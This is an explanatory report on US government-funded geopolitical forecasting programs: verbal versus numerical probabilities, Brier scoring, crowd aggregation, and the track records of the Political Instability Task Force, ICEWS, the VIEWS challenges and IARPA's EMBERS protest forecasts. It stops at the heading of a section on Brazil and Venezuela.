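# Government-funded geopolitical forecasting programs and what they teach about relying on AI forecasts

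## How geopolitical forecasts are made, scored and combined

Geopolitical forecasting means estimating how likely political and military events are, such as the start of a war or the fall of a government. Intelligence analysts have always done this, usually in words. Since the 1990s, the United States and some other governments have also paid researchers to make numerical forecasts, using statistical models, tournaments and markets, and to check them against what happened. The results set the human standard for today's AI forecasters, which are systems built on a language model that search for information and give probabilities. A good score shows that a set of forecasts was accurate, but not that the forecasts answered the questions a decision depends on or that officials used them well.

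Three American agencies paid for most of the work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded statistical models of civil war and state collapse. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded crisis-warning models. In 2001 it also began testing markets in contracts on Middle Eastern instability and terrorism, a project that the watchdog group POGO recounts in *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk*. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) dates from 2007, according to IARPA's *Our Mission*, and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. IARPA funds research and leaves operations to those agencies. It has paid for forecasting tournaments, automated protest forecasts, a prediction market for analysts and systems that combine people with models, often by having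 research teams compete, as C4ISRNET's *IARPA's high-stakes intelligence experiment* (2015) describes.

### From words to numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence officials issued an estimate calling a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. One said about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

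Kent's remedy was a fixed vocabulary in which "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom he nicknamed the poets, thought this made language falsely precise and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent deplored the second point but admitted it was true, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. A CIA survey by David Wark, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

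The best-known example of a vaguely worded forecast being misread comes from the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which a CIA-trained force of Cuban exiles failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. Early that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, cites Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion as showing that the Chiefs had privately put the chance at about 30 percent. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take "fair" to mean "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as favorable. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

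A numerical probability would have fixed only some of the memorandum's problems. The Chiefs also wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and that they had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports. They did not say when success should come or how to recognize it. Kennedy would have known from "thirty percent" that the odds were poor, but not how much they would change if he sent more troops.

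ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives US analysts an official scale that ties seven grades of likelihood to percentage ranges. For example, "likely" or "probable" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Analysts may not follow this scale closely, though the evidence here is one person's impression. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used it.

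Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for an IARPA tournament, and rounded each one to the middle of its band on a verbal scale. Rounding to two bands, roughly what an analyst conveys by writing "we judge", raised the forecasts' average error by 31 percent. Rounding to three bands, equivalent to low, medium and high confidence, raised it by 12 percent. The official seven-grade scale raised it by less than 1 percent for the whole group, but by about 6 percent for the superforecasters, the 2 percent with the best records. The superforecasters' percentage is larger partly because their errors were so small to begin with. So for most analysts, a well-defined set of seven words would serve nearly as well as numbers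 if writers and readers both kept to the definitions. The Yugoslavia estimate and the Bay of Pigs memorandum went wrong because their writers and readers had no shared definitions.

### The missing record

Clear probabilities make it possible to measure how accurate forecasts are, but for most of its history the intelligence community did not do so. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) found that the agencies had never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates. Instead, reviewers graded how analysts had reasoned and handled sources, and investigators looked for the causes of conspicuous failures, such as the judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Neither kind of review shows how often the agencies are right, and a team can follow every rule of good practice and still be wrong.

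Officials and scholars gave several reasons for not measuring the accuracy of intelligence forecasts. One was that a single outcome can't prove a 70 percent forecast wrong, because the forecast allows a 30 percent chance that the event won't happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser replied that luck evens out over many judgments, as it does for a poker player. Skeptics also held that every intelligence question is unique, so there is no frequency to compare a forecast with. But scoring is meant to show which analysts' judgment to trust, which would be unnecessary if the same questions kept recurring, because anyone could then estimate the odds from past results. Cost was another concern, but a CIA veteran had guessed that nearly twenty years of estimates held at least 25,000 judgments, or about 1,250 a year, which a small office could score.

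Resistance inside the agencies was probably the harder obstacle. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman reported in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many officials preferred critical review to measurement. They nevertheless scored ten unclassified or declassified products, using a method that handles verbal forecasts. The results were rather flattering, because events forecast in stronger language occurred more often. An agency with such a record could show it to a congressional committee after the next surprise, instead of being judged by the public on its worst failure. Yet Friedman notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that most national security bureaucracies still do not collect such data systematically.

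### Questions, base rates and calibration

Scoring starts with a forecasting question, which has a deadline and written rules for deciding which answer turned out to be true. "Is Assad in trouble?" would have to become something like "Will Bashar al-Assad be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2017?", with rules that say what counts as ousted. Friedman and colleagues call this requirement the main way IARPA's tournament questions differed from real policy work, where much of what officials want to know is hard to word so precisely.

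Forecasters often begin from a base rate, which is how often an event happens in comparable cases. If there were 4 coups in 100 comparable country-years, then 4 percent is a sensible starting estimate for the chance of a coup in such a country this year. Reports of troops moving in the capital would raise that estimate. The choice of comparison group matters because military regimes will give a different figure from poor countries in general. The Good Judgment Project therefore trained its volunteers to consider several comparison groups before turning to the details of the case (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

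Forecasters are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 30 percent of the events they give a 30 percent chance occur. Friedman tested calibration on nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were answering a survey quickly, mostly about present facts such as the size of NATO's defense spending, so the figures reflect first instincts rather than finished analysis. By contrast, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that its analysts were too cautious.

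Forecasters need discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that will not. In a place where it rains one day in ten, a meteorologist who predicts a 10 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, reflects both qualities. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better:

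Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Scores in this version run from 0 to 1.

A second version adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. The same forecast gave 30 percent to "no", so if the event happens the sum is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Scores run from 0 to 2, and on yes-or-no questions they are exactly double those of the first version.

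| Forecast | Event happens, 0–1 scale | Event does not happen, 0–1 scale | Event happens, 0–2 scale | Event does not happen, 0–2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Published scores use both scales, often without a label, and even specialists confuse the two. Mellers and colleagues define the score as a sum, but for a 60 percent forecast that comes true they print 0.16, the score on the other scale, instead of 0.32. A 0.16 from one program and a 0.32 from another may therefore represent identical performance.

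When a score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. Reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 90 percent to look bold raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100 percent raises it to 0.30. A logarithmic score has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty.

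The officials in Friedman's survey averaged 0.280 on the 0 to 1 scale, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to everything. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed this knowledge. Two minutes of reading about overconfidence improved the average to 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read the material, but even the better score was worse than always answering "50 percent".

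Scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly, because some questions are harder than others. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a coin and a deck of cards. The best possible forecast for heads is 50 percent, which scores 0.25 every time, while the best possible forecast that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace is 1 in 13, which averages about 0.071 (they print 0.077, which is 1/13 itself). The coin forecaster's score is more than three times as high, and therefore worse, even though neither forecast could be improved. In general, a perfectly calibrated forecast of p has an expected score of p × (1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as events become rare or nearly certain. A very low average may therefore reflect easy questions, and it is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing rare events. In a fair contest, everyone forecasts the same questions over the same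 period.

A question may stay open for months while forecasters revise their answers, and on the last day the answer is often obvious. Tournament organizers therefore tend to use a mean daily Brier score. They score the forecast that stands on each day, average over the days, and then average over questions. Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. Someone who says 60 percent for five days and 90 percent for the other five scores (5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.085. Someone who waits until the tenth day to move from 60 to 90 scores a worse 0.145. The method rewards early warning, which is most of what a government wants from a forecast.

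### Markets, polls and averages

Governments rarely rely on one forecaster, and the programs tried two main ways of drawing a single probability out of a crowd.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and sells for 30 cents, the price implies a 30 percent probability. A trader who thinks the real chance is 40 percent expects to make 10 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who have more money, or are more willing to risk it, move the price further. The market records little about each trader, mainly whether they thought the price was too low or too high.

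In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. The organizer keeps a record of each participant's forecasts that can be scored, so the algorithm can give more weight to people with good records and less to outdated forecasts. Someone has to design those weighting rules, whereas in a market, trading determines how much each person's view counts.

Combining many forecasts into one, called aggregation, helps partly because of arithmetic. Suppose one person says 50 percent, another says 90 percent, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70 percent, has a squared error of 0.09. If the event does not happen, the averaged forecast's error is again 0.04 lower than the average of their errors. Under this scoring, the average forecast never does worse than the forecasters do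 on average, though the best individual may still beat it.

The larger gain comes when people make different mistakes. If one forecaster is 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, their average is exactly right. Mellers and colleagues give this as the statistical case for having forecasters work alone, since independent errors tend to cancel. Shared errors do not. Let each forecaster's error have a standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. With n forecasters, the variance of the average error is

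ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

Adding forecasters to a crowd reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and are independent, averaging 100 people's forecasts reduces it to 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it falls only to about 10 points, and adding another thousand people would barely change it.

The average of many forecasts is often too cautious, because each person has only some of the evidence and hedges accordingly. Organizers can correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. Extremizing can't correct a factual mistake that the forecasters share. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Polling more analysts who read the same reports would have produced the same answer, and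 extremizing would have increased the stated confidence in it.

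## Statistical warning models: the Political Instability Task Force and ICEWS

A statistical warning model estimates a country's risk of crisis from data on many countries over many years, without requiring anyone's opinion on the particular case. The United States has funded two large efforts of this kind. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics, grew out of the State Failures Project of the mid-1990s. Its best-known model forecasts two years ahead from a few slow-changing features of a country. DARPA's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began in 2007, forecasts month by month and relies heavily on data that software extracts from news reports.

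### Four variables, two years ahead

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues described the task force's model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They defined instability as any civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, any genocide or mass killing of political opponents, or any "adverse regime change", such as a coup against a democracy or the collapse of central government. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, so a crisis began in 1.9 percent of the about 7,500 country-years they studied.

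The task force used a case-control design, a method medical researchers often use to study a rare disease by comparing each patient with a few similar healthy people. For a crisis that began in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, the researchers randomly picked three countries in the region that had been stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four using data from 1967. Matching by region and year kept the model from merely reflecting the fact that Africa has more crises than Europe. The researchers had usable data for 117 crises, which they compared with 351 stable cases, and they repeated the random draw three times to check that the results held.

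The researchers tried many variables and kept four. The table shows how much each one multiplies the odds of a crisis (the chance that one happens divided by the chance that one doesn't).

| Variable | Comparison | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Regime type | Partial autocracy, against full autocracy | 6.4 |
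| Regime type | Partial democracy without factionalism, against full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Neighbors | Four or more bordering states in armed conflict, against fewer | 22.0 |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 |
| Discrimination | State-led discrimination against a minority, against none | 1.9 |

Some of these estimates are very uncertain: the range for factional partial democracies runs from 13.5 to 101. Still, the paper's main result was that countries with competitive elections and winner-take-all politics, such as Thailand before its 2006 coup, are most at risk. The political scientist James Vreeland had objected that the coding of factionalism already includes low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence,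 and the effect of regime type did not shrink. The objection also matters less for forecasting than for explanation, because early violence is a good warning sign.

The model gives each country-year a risk score, and the researchers chose the cutoff that made the error rates for crises and stable cases about equal. With that cutoff, the model correctly classified 80.3 percent of the crises and 81.8 percent of the stable cases. Neural networks did not do substantially better. Accuracy fell only to about 75 percent when the model used data from four years before a crisis instead of two, as expected for a model based on conditions that change slowly.

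For a harder test, the researchers checked how well the model would have forecast crises from 1995 to 2004. They ranked all eligible countries by risk each year, using weights estimated only from earlier data. Of the 21 crises that began, 18 were in countries the model had ranked in the top fifth two years before. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers had chosen the four variables after looking at crises up to 2003. A later reassessment, *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the same period as the test. An agency that expected the model to stay 80 percent accurate would have been too optimistic.

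### Why most alarms are false

Even if the 80 percent figure held up, most of the model's warnings would be wrong. Suppose that crises begin in 2 percent of countries each year, and that a model is right 80 percent of the time about both crises and non-crises. In 1,000 country-years there are 20 crises, and the model catches 16. It also raises a false alarm in 20 percent of the 980 quiet country-years, which makes 196. Only 16 of its 212 alarms are true, or about 7.5 percent. In general,

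share of alarms that are true = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

where b is the base rate, s is the share of crises that the model catches, and c is the share of quiet cases that it correctly leaves alone. To make half its alarms true while still catching 16 crises, the model would have to be right about 98.4 percent of the quiet cases.

The task force's own test gave almost exactly this result. Between 1995 and 2004 the model flagged 251 country-years, and a crisis began in 18 of them, or 7 percent. In the matched sample, about 60 percent of the alarms were true, because the researchers had chosen the cases so that a quarter were crises. Case-control studies are good for finding risk factors, but their success rates don't apply to the real world, where crises are fifty times rarer than calm.

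Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the same test, someone who forecast "no crisis" for every country in every year would have missed every crisis but still been right 98 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the model.

Lowering the cutoff for a warning catches more conflicts but also raises more false alarms. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) used a much-cited civil war model by James Fearon and David Laitin to forecast conflicts from 2000 to 2009. Fearon and Laitin had built the model to explain wars, not to forecast them. With a cutoff of 10 percent, it caught 15 of 40 new conflicts and raised 245 false alarms. With a cutoff of 50 percent, it raised no false alarms but caught only two conflicts. Giving every country the 3 percent base rate would have scored about as well as the model, whose Brier score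 was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1.

An alarm that is right only 7 percent of the time can still be useful. That rate is about four times the base rate, and in the task force's test only 3 of the 995 unflagged country-years had a crisis. A measure that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if it costs less than 7 percent of what the harm would cost. Assigning an analyst to watch the country or updating a contingency plan easily meets this standard, but closing an embassy usually would not.

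The model is less useful for deciding how to prevent a crisis. Infant mortality is a good sign of how well a state functions, but lowering it with a vaccination campaign wouldn't necessarily avert a coup. Goldstone and colleagues thought political institutions might be easier to change than mountainous terrain or population size, but they warned that reform can be destabilizing. Countries moving toward democracy often pass through the intermediate regimes that have the highest risk in the model.

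### From news reports to monthly forecasts

ICEWS was meant to give military commands more current warnings. Schrodt (2013), in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, put its funding at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and called it the largest quantitative conflict project since the 1970s. As Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, described it, the system covered 29 countries in the area of the US Pacific Command, from China and India to Fiji, and forecast five kinds of event:

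- rebellion, in which an organized group seeks autonomy or independence
- insurgency, in which it seeks to overthrow the central government
- ethnic or religious violence not aimed at the government
- domestic political crisis, such as disruptive strikes or clashes short of rebellion
- international crisis, meaning conflict or raised tension between states

The input was event data, which are machine-coded records of who did what to whom. Given a sentence such as "Police in Manila arrested three opposition leaders on Monday," the software looks up the names and verb phrases in large dictionaries and uses the grammar to work out who acted on whom. It then records the date, place, source (Philippine police), target (the opposition) and type of action (arrest). In its first phase, ICEWS processed 8 million news stories, coding only the first four sentences of each, and extracted about 3 million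 events. Models that can't read the stories can use monthly counts of these events, such as threats or clashes between a government and its opponents.

Ward and his team reported that improvements had raised the coding's precision from 50 percent to over 70 percent, while human coders reached about 80 percent at best. Schrodt's rule of thumb was that the square root of a measure's reliability limits the accuracy of any forecast based on it, so data that are 80 percent reliable would allow at most about 90 percent accuracy.

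The Duke University team's rebellion model, for example, used counts of hostile statements between the government and the opposition, such as demands and threats. The effect of these statements could vary with the number of ethnic groups shut out of power, on the theory that excluded groups have a reason to rebel but that many separate groups find it hard to organize together. The researchers also added conditions such as how close an election was. The model then gave a probability of rebellion for each country and month, up to three months ahead.

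Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, combined models from several research groups. According to a DARPA chart that Schrodt reproduced, the combination forecast more accurately than any one model. *ICEWS Publications*, a list of the program's papers, includes work that combined forecasts using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, estimated here from past cases. When two forecasting models rely on the same news stories, such a network can learn not to count their shared evidence twice, which a simple average cannot do.

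DARPA set targets for accuracy (the share of all forecasts that are right), precision (the share of alarms that are right), and recall (the share of crises that the system predicts). According to the DARPA chart, the first-phase forecasts beat the targets for rebellion, insurgency, and ethnic or religious violence, but the chart did not list domestic or international crises among the successes. Schrodt also compared the targets with his own tests, which used GDELT, a public collection of event data, to forecast some of the same events six months ahead.

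| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS target | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Rebellion, 2005–2006 | 91% | 87% | 67% |
| International conflict, 2005–2006 | 92% | 65% | 66% |
| Ethnic or religious violence, 2007–2008 | 98% | 75% | 84% |
| International conflict, 2007–2008 | 95% | 92% | 64% |

Because most months were quiet, all four forecasts easily passed the accuracy target, even though three of them missed about a third of the crises.

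From 2010, the Pacific and Southern Commands tested ICEWS, and Lockheed Martin began moving parts of it into a planning system at US Strategic Command. The operational version grew to cover 167 countries and use more than 80 weighted models, and Lockheed Martin claimed that its forecasts were over 90 percent accurate. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reported that new stories entered the database within about 10 to 15 minutes, and that the system had forecast Paraguay's 2012 political crisis three months ahead. One success chosen by a program's supporters is weak evidence of accuracy without a count of the false alarms and misses. Outsiders would have trouble counting these for later years, because the public record of which events happened, the *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, is now marked as no longer supported.

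### Old wars and new ones

ICEWS aimed for 75 percent of its alarms to be true, while only 7 percent of the task force model's alarms were. Most of the gap comes from what each one forecast. The task force left out countries already in crisis and tried to forecast only new crises. ICEWS forecast whether a country would be in crisis in a given period, and a country that was in crisis last month usually still is. Counting these ongoing crises makes crises much more common in the data. If 14 percent of country-months are in conflict, about 39 percent of alarms would be true for the same 80 percent model that had 7.5 percent true alarms.

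That 14 percent is the actual rate in a test of a worldwide model that Ward and colleagues published in 2013, after their work on ICEWS. The model used coded news along with measures such as child mortality and the share of the population excluded from power. In months that the researchers had held back, it was right 94 percent of the time, and 86 percent of its alarms were true. But at most about two dozen of the 286 conflict-months belonged to conflicts that began during the test. The model gave these four new conflicts the following probabilities in the month they started.

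| New conflict | Start | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.04% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.04% |

The model missed all four at the 50 percent cutoff that produced its impressive overall figures. A month after fighting began in Libya and Syria, its probability for each was still about 0.04 percent. This is probably in part because the model based each country's starting level of risk on its history, which helps with countries that fight often but makes the model slow to react when a long-quiet dictatorship breaks down.

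*Wired* had criticized ICEWS in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that led to these wars. The Duke group replied on its blog, in *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), that the program had covered only Asia at the time. That defense is fair, but the group's own worldwide model did no better on Libya and Syria, even in a retrospective test.

### Models against "no change"

Without any model, a forecaster can correctly predict that ongoing wars will continue by assuming that next month will be like last month. A warning model has to beat this "no change" baseline to show that its data and statistics add anything. Ward and colleagues declined to make the comparison in 2013, arguing that such a rule could not count as a theory of why rare events begin. That is true, but a government buying forecasts needs to know what they add to what it already knows.

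The clearest evidence comes from contests run by VIEWS, a conflict forecasting project based at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University. In the first, research teams predicted changes in the number of people killed in conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change on the common measures. Even sophisticated machine learning tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

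For the 2023/24 challenge, the organizers asked for a probability for each possible number of deaths in every country and month, and in small grid squares across Africa and the Middle East. Hegre and colleagues explain that a single number would not be enough, because a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of one death both average about one death but call for very different preparations. Thirteen teams took part, with methods that ranged from simple statistics to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They submitted their forecasts before the test year, July 2024 to June 2025.

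The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to such forecasts. It adds up the squared errors of the forecast's probabilities for every question of the form "Will there be at most x deaths?", so lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 100. It scores 0.1² × 100 = 1 if nobody dies and 0.9² × 100 = 81 if 100 people die. In the second case it beats a flat forecast of zero, which would score 100.

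The organizers also entered some simple baselines. One, called Conflictology, takes the death tolls of a country's last 12 months and treats each as equally likely to recur, which anyone could do in a spreadsheet. The organizers added it after the contest had started, on the advice of the scoring committee, although one team had independently entered a method based on the same logic. PRIO reported that as of February 2025, with several months of the test year left, Conflictology led the 13 teams in both the country and the grid rankings. A model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, which treats countries as moving between states of conflict, was close behind in the country ranking.

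The models may still have been useful for early warning, which the score barely rewards. Conflictology always forecasts zero deaths in a country that has been peaceful for a year, so it can't warn of a new war there. Suppose a better model correctly gives a 0.6 percent chance that 100 people will die there next month, which is roughly the monthly risk in the countries that the task force's model flagged. Its forecast would improve the expected score by only 0.006² × 100, or 0.0036 points. For comparison, always forecasting zero deaths scored an average of about 57 points from 2018 to 2023. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how well a model tracks the size of existing wars, and a government that wants warning of new ones would have to score those cases separately.

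## EMBERS: automated protest forecasts from open sources

ICEWS forecast crises by country and month. A team led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS for IARPA to forecast individual protests, including the day, the city, the group that would take part and its reason for protesting. From November 2012, EMBERS emailed these warnings to the government without human review.

EMBERS was one of three entries in IARPA's Open Source Indicators program, which ran from April 2012 to April 2015. The program aimed to "beat the news" by combining early signs of events from many kinds of publicly available ("open source") data, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*. Virginia Tech led EMBERS, and HRL Laboratories and Raytheon BBN Technologies led the other teams. Virginia Tech's contract was worth over $22 million, according to the Discovery Analytics Center's *Network Science*, and Virginia Tech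 reported that EMBERS was named the program's winner in March 2014. The system also forecast disease outbreaks and elections, but its builders found civil unrest the hardest to forecast. They tested it mainly on ten Latin American countries, where protests happen daily and newspapers cover them well.

### From public posts to a warning

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that took in about 15 gigabytes of data a day. To forecast protests, the system used news, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages, exchange rates, traffic on the anonymity network Tor, and event data from ICEWS and GDELT.

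Software first identified the language of each text, picked out names and places, and turned phrases about time into calendar dates. For example, "Friday" in a tweet of June 10, 2014 became June 13. *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that this step was right just over 80 percent of the time. Locations were also hard to determine, because only about 5 percent of tweets carried coordinates and a news story may mention several places. One story about a student march in Caracas also quoted the mayor of nearby Baruta. The software chose Caracas, but with a confidence of only 0.42, compared with 0.26 for Baruta.

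Five models then worked in parallel:

- The planned protest model looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- The volume model used a regression to turn daily counts of protest-related words, along with exchange rates, Tor use and event data, into a probability of unrest in each country.
- The query expansion model started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets containing them, added other words that stood out in those tweets, and repeated the search until the list settled. In Venezuela it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which nobody would have put on a fixed list.
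- The cascade model measured how a topic spread from Twitter users to their followers, and forecast protests for the next day.
- The baseline model used no news or social media. If protests with the same place, group, reason and weekday had occurred at least twice in three months, it forecast another one two weeks ahead.

A final program merged the results. It removed duplicates and filled in missing details with whatever had been most common in past protests. If a warning named an unlikely city, the program could substitute a nearby one with a history of such protests. It also deleted warnings it predicted would score badly, leaving about 40 a day. So even if a warning began with a tweet, its city or group might have come from past patterns.

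### Matching warnings to protests

To test the system, analysts at the research organization MITRE read newspapers and recorded protests by hand in what the program called the Gold Standard Report. Each month, an algorithm paired warnings with protests, using each one only once. A warning could be paired with a protest only if both were in the same country, the forecast date was within seven days of the actual date, and EMBERS sent the warning before the day a newspaper reported the protest. A stricter version also required the forecast location to be within 300 kilometers of the actual one. The algorithm chose the combination of allowed pairs with the best quality scores.

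The quality score gave up to one point each for date, place, type of protest and group. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) works through an example from Brazil in March 2013.

| Part | Warning | Actual protest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 10 | March 8 | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Type | Nonviolent, about wages | Nonviolent, about housing | 0.66 |
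| Group | Education | Education | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 3.09 |

A warning with the wrong day, town and reason can therefore score about 3 out of 4. Correctly predicting whether a protest would be violent added only a third of a point, though this matters a great deal to an embassy. The number of protesters did not affect the score.

The program also measured precision, the share of warnings that matched a protest, and recall, the share of protests that matched a warning. Lead time was the average number of days between a warning and the first newspaper report of the matching protest. The probability score was 1 minus the Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale, so higher scores were better.

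In the example, EMBERS sent the warning on March 3, and a newspaper first reported the protest on March 9. The lead time was six days, although the protest was only five days away. Under this rule, a warning sent on the day of a protest, or even afterward, could count as a forecast if no newspaper had reported the protest yet. *Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) found that other research on predicting protests also blurred the line between forecasting an event and detecting one already under way.

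### Results against IARPA's targets

IARPA set targets for each year of the program. Muthiah and colleagues reported these results:

| Measure | Month 12 target | Month 12 result | Month 24 target | Month 24 result | Month 36 target | Month 36 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Precision | 50% | 59% | 65% | 94% | 80% | 87% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 79% |
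| Quality score | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

EMBERS easily beat its targets for lead time and precision but missed its target for quality score every year. Recall dropped in the second year as precision rose, which is the usual trade-off. Some analysts preferred many warnings that they could filter themselves, while others were studying one country and wanted only the reliable ones, so the team let them adjust the balance between recall and precision.

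High precision means less here than it would for coups or civil wars, because protests are so common that a warning can easily match one by luck. If a country had two protests a day, a system that sent two warnings for each day would have 100 percent precision and recall under the looser matching rule, even if it picked the city, group and reason at random. Each warning would also get at least 1.66 quality points, for the right date, the right country and the fact that a protest took place.

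Such figures depend heavily on the matching rule. *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* (Compton, Lee and colleagues, 2014) described HRL's system, which searched social media for announcements of coming protests. Of its 2,596 forecasts from the second half of 2013, 46 percent matched a reported protest on the exact date and within 100 kilometers, according to the abstract reprinted by infoDOCKET (2015). That may be no worse than EMBERS's 87 percent, which counted forecasts that were off by up to a week.

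The probability scores were also less impressive than they look, because they seem to have come mostly from the high match rate rather than from telling strong warnings from weak ones. If EMBERS had given every warning the same probability, equal to the share of warnings that turned out to match, it would have scored about 0.76, 0.94 and 0.89 in the three years. Its actual scores were all slightly lower, though nobody could have known those shares in advance.

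A fairer test compares EMBERS with a simple model that issues warnings at the rate of the past three months. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS's quality score was higher than the simple model's by about 0.4 points under the looser matching rule and 1.0 under the stricter one. In 2013 EMBERS also produced nearly twice as many perfect matches. Its advantage came mainly in unusual months. In a quiet month such as November 2013, the simple model did about as well.

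EMBERS's baseline model did well too. In one month's results, its matched warnings averaged 3.0 for quality, compared with 2.97 for query expansion, 2.88 for the volume model and 2.76 for the planned protest model. The other models were still useful because each found protests that the rest missed. The baseline model probably also helped with lead time, since it always forecast two weeks ahead, while the planned protest model's lead time averaged only about four days in March 2014.

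### Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014

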